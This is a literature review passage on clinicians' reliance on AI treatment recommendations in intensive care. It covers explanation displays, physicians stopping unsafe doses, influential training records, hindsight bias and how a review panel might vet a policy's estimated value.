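On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI's effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher with the chart of measurements than with the written recommendation alone, and its usefulness 0.83 points higher. However, they chose exactly what the AI recommended in about 42% of decisions with or without a chart. Clinicians who had not seen the recommendation matched it 33% of the time. Because everyone saw the displays in the same order, some of the increase in confidence may have come from growing familiarity with the system.

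The chart that raised confidence showed how the model had classified the patient, but contained no evidence that the recommended treatment worked. The chart of estimated values came closer to providing that evidence, but one clinician followed the recommendation because they took a higher score to mean that past patients had done better. The scores were actually the model's predictions, which could be wrong for any of the reasons that value estimates are unreliable.

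The researchers also estimated the value of the whole policy by weighted importance sampling, at 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. They used this estimate to check that they had rebuilt the model correctly and did not ask the clinicians to judge it. The study therefore shows how clinicians use such a model's recommendations, but not whether they can tell that its estimated benefit is doubtful.

A larger experiment also found that explanations had little effect on decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed two drugs for simulated patients. Seeing an AI's suggested doses strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match whether the explanations had changed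 their prescriptions. Researchers who ask clinicians only whether they like a display may therefore learn little about its effect on their decisions.

### Stopping unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians would stop dangerous AI recommendations. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change the doses. They knew that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

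Festor and colleagues wrote the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. They asked each physician whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts physicians who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion.

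How useful these rates are depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, physicians would stop about 42 of them and miss eight. They would also stop about 276 of the 950 safe ones, so only 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Real errors may also be harder to catch than these extreme doses.

Physicians can spot an extreme dose more easily than a bad value estimate, because they know roughly what dose a patient needs. Nobody has comparable experience of how many points of reward a treatment rule should earn. A rule's benefit can also be greatly overestimated even when every dose it recommends is ordinary.

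#### Influential training examples on the screen

The same experiment came closest to testing influential records. Each recommendation had four explanations. One described the three training examples that had supposedly influenced the model most. The others gave the recommended treatment's estimated advantage over alternatives, the predicted change in mortality and the five most important inputs. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians looked.

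The physicians rated the training examples lowest, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Yet they looked at the training examples more than at any other explanation, relative to the space each occupied, although this may be because the examples contained more text. They gave more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but did not clearly give more attention to the explanations beside the unsafe ones. The study had only 19 physicians, so it could have missed a difference.

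This result is weak evidence against showing clinicians influential records. Nagendran and colleagues displayed the same explanations for a patient whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so the training examples could not have helped anyone tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones. The physicians also saw four explanations at once and spent an average of only 5.4 minutes on each patient. Most importantly, the examples were records that influenced a recommendation, not a value estimate.

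### How the AI did on similar cases

Another approach is to tell people how accurate an AI has been on cases like the present one. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. They cite a controlled study of 272 people in which information about similar cases improved decisions but a statement of overall accuracy did not.

None of the evidence in that study came from medical decisions. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) describe the original experiment in *Beyond Predictions*. They recruited US adults through Prolific and asked them to predict whether strangers earned more than $80,000 a year. They chose this task partly because it needed no expertise. Participants made ten practice predictions and 40 that could earn them a bonus, and learned the correct answer after each one. The AI was right 80% of the time.

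| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. Showing accuracy on similar people therefore helped, but showing a plain confidence score helped at least as much.

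The extra information could also mislead participants. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that in half of the AI's errors, its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were misleadingly high. In those cases, the odds that participants followed the AI were 2.8 times as high with a confidence score as with the prediction alone, and 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar people. When the figures were appropriately low, the odds fell by 39% and 45%, respectively. Gurney and colleagues describe the information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues' results do not support this, since participants who saw that information in those cases followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction. They followed it somewhat less often than the confidence group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

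The idea is difficult to apply to a treatment rule because nobody knows how past patients would have done under a rule that clinicians did not follow, whereas Behzad and colleagues could look up what each person earned. A hospital could instead tell clinicians how many similar patients received the recommended treatment and what happened to them. That would show how much evidence there is, but the outcomes could still be misleading because sicker patients may have received different treatments.

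### Examples compared with other explanations

Some evidence suggests that people use examples better than lists of important inputs. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared the two in non-medical tasks, one using tables of data and one using text. The lists, which scored the inputs, did not improve decisions and led people to rely too much on incorrect predictions. Examples of similar cases reduced that reliance and helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone.

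Examples can also change how people see the case. In *Won't you see my neighbor*, researchers showed people the images that a classifier's network treated as most similar to a new image. This helped people predict the classifier's output, but there were signs that it also influenced their own opinion of what the image showed. A clinician who reads the neighbours of an influential record might similarly accept the model's measure of which patients are alike, even though the review is meant to question it.

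In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) consider the usual explanations of a model's predictions from medical images, such as heat maps and Shapley values. They argue that these describe what affected a prediction but give physicians nothing to check against their own knowledge of disease. The method they propose retrieves material that physicians can check. Influential records have the same advantage if clinicians see the original charts.

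Medical experiments with other kinds of explanation give little reason to expect that more information will improve clinicians' judgement. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), people deciding how urgently to refer patients were right 51% of the time without an AI. They did better with one, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further and took longer to read. Even with its help, they did worse than the AI alone, which was right in 80% of these cases. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of breast-cancer images, clinicians were more accurate with AI support, but two of the later versions of the display reduced their accuracy by about 7 percentage points compared with the first.

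Expertise also affects how much clinicians gain from AI advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Correct advice helped the non-radiologists, while the radiologists were already so accurate on most cases that they had little room to improve. The analysis used only six cases.

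Researchers can score all of these tasks against a correct answer. The correct answer for a value estimate usually remains unknown unless someone runs a trial, so clinicians rarely get feedback that would help them learn to recognize a bad estimate.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians may not want to examine a model's data while they are treating patients. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use an AI's output, when it was relevant and how to act on it. The experts gave more weight to technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians largely left it to their institutions to establish that a system was trustworthy, but said they had little legal or organizational support for dealing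 with errors or uncertainty.

Some of the intensive-care clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* also said their general trust in a system would depend on evidence they read before using it. One expected to either adopt the tool or find enough faults in its methods to reject it. Several wanted proof that the tool improved patients' outcomes, and the most common suggestion was a randomized trial. None asked to see past patients' records, but the researchers did not offer that option.

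These groups are small, and what people ask for may differ from what helps them. But if clinicians expect their hospital to have checked a system, someone at the hospital has to check it before it reaches the ward.

### Bedside use and review before deployment

Nearly all of the experiments above concern a clinician at the bedside, who has minutes to decide whether a recommendation suits one patient, whereas a panel reviewing a system before deployment can spend days deciding whether to believe the estimated benefit.

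A panel reading old records has more time than a clinician at the bedside but can't examine the patient. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* said they would next gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure responded or by using ultrasound. A panel can, however, read the full notes, compare many patients and ask analysts to repeat a calculation, none of which is practical while a patient's blood pressure is falling.

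#### Hindsight

Panel members usually know how each patient's stay ended, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once it is known. This bias could make them too willing to call a record representative. For example, if a chart records a death, a reviewer may reinterpret earlier signs as warnings and find the death believable, even if the recorded outcome is wrong. Hindsight could also make a reviewer blame a reasonable treatment for a bad result.

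Researchers could measure the effect by giving two groups of clinicians the same chart up to the moment of treatment, then telling one group that the patient survived and the other that the patient died. If most clinicians in both groups found the ending they were given believable, their approval would be weak evidence that a recorded outcome was correct. But both endings may be plausible for a very ill patient, so the test would work best with cases where other clinicians have agreed beforehand that one ending is very unlikely.

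#### Disagreement between experts

Experts often disagree even with the same information. Before seeing the AI's advice, the physicians in the eye-tracking analysis prescribed fluid doses that differed from their colleagues' average by a mean of 217 millilitres an hour. They may find it easier to agree on what is dangerous. When Nagendran and colleagues tested the cases on other doctors, 93% of the doctors' ratings matched the intended label of safe or unsafe. This suggests asking reviewers whether a patient's course is believable rather than whether the treatment was best.

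Using several reviewers shows how much a verdict depends on the person giving it, but simple agreement is misleading when most records are acceptable. Two people who each approve 90% of records at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If these two reviewers agreed on 85% of records, kappa would be only 0.17.

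The panel also needs a rule for combining verdicts. Suppose each reviewer rejects 83% of bad records and 29% of sound ones, the rates at which the physicians in Festor's study stopped unsafe and safe recommendations. Suppose also that an influence analysis flags six records, as it did in the low-blood-pressure study. If reviewers make mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

| Who must reject a record | Chance of rejecting a given bad record | Chance of rejecting at least one of six sound records |
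|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 83% | 87% |
| Two of three reviewers | 92% | 74% |
| All three reviewers | 57% | 14% |

If one rejected record is enough to reject the estimate, a single reviewer would nearly always reject an estimate based on six sound records. Requiring all three reviewers to agree before rejecting a record prevents most false alarms but misses many bad records. Reviewers' real error rates on this task are unknown, and reviewers who read the same incomplete chart will tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel would probably help less than it does in the table. A discussion after the independent verdicts could resolve some disagreements, for example if one reviewer had noticed an entry the others missed.

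#### The cost of review

If three clinicians each spend 30 minutes on each of six records, the review takes nine hours of their time. That is little compared with a trial, but developers would have to repeat the review whenever they changed the policy, because a different policy has different influential records. Reading the full notes or discussing disagreements would take longer.

Explanations can also make decisions feel harder. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, clinicians rated cases about one point more difficult on a seven-point scale when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no AI. Extra effort is worthwhile if it leads clinicians to reconsider a doubtful claim, but it is wasted on records that cannot reveal what is wrong with the claim. A panel should therefore check the effective sample size and how many patients received the recommended treatments before it reads any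 charts.

### The experiment nobody has run

No study appears to have measured whether seeing influential records helps clinicians detect a bad value estimate. The experiments on AI advice tested whether people followed recommendations. The low-blood-pressure study asked one intensivist about individual records but did not test the intensivist's judgement of the estimate.

Researchers could test how well clinicians judge value estimates by using a simulator, where a policy's true value can be calculated. They would show clinicians a set of estimates, some accurate and some badly wrong, and ask which ones to believe. One group would see only each estimate and its confidence interval. A second group would also see randomly chosen records, and a third would also see the records that most influenced the estimate. Comparing the last two groups would show whether influential records help clinicians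 more than random ones.

Another group could see the influential records along with the analysts' opinion of the estimate. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) similarly separated information from advice in an experiment on emergency trauma care. Its 35 clinicians judged some cases without AI support, some with information from an AI, and some with information and a recommendation. Without this separation, researchers can't tell whether people reasoned from the evidence or followed the advice.

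The researchers should include several kinds of error, because seeing the influential records might help clinicians find a mistyped blood pressure that dominates an estimate, but not a timing error repeated in every record. The researchers should also count how often clinicians reject accurate estimates, since someone who rejected everything would catch every bad one. If clinicians recognized half of the bad estimates without records and 65% with them, the study would need about 170 judgements of bad estimates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If each clinician judged ten bad estimates, each group would need at least 17 clinicians, and probably more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.
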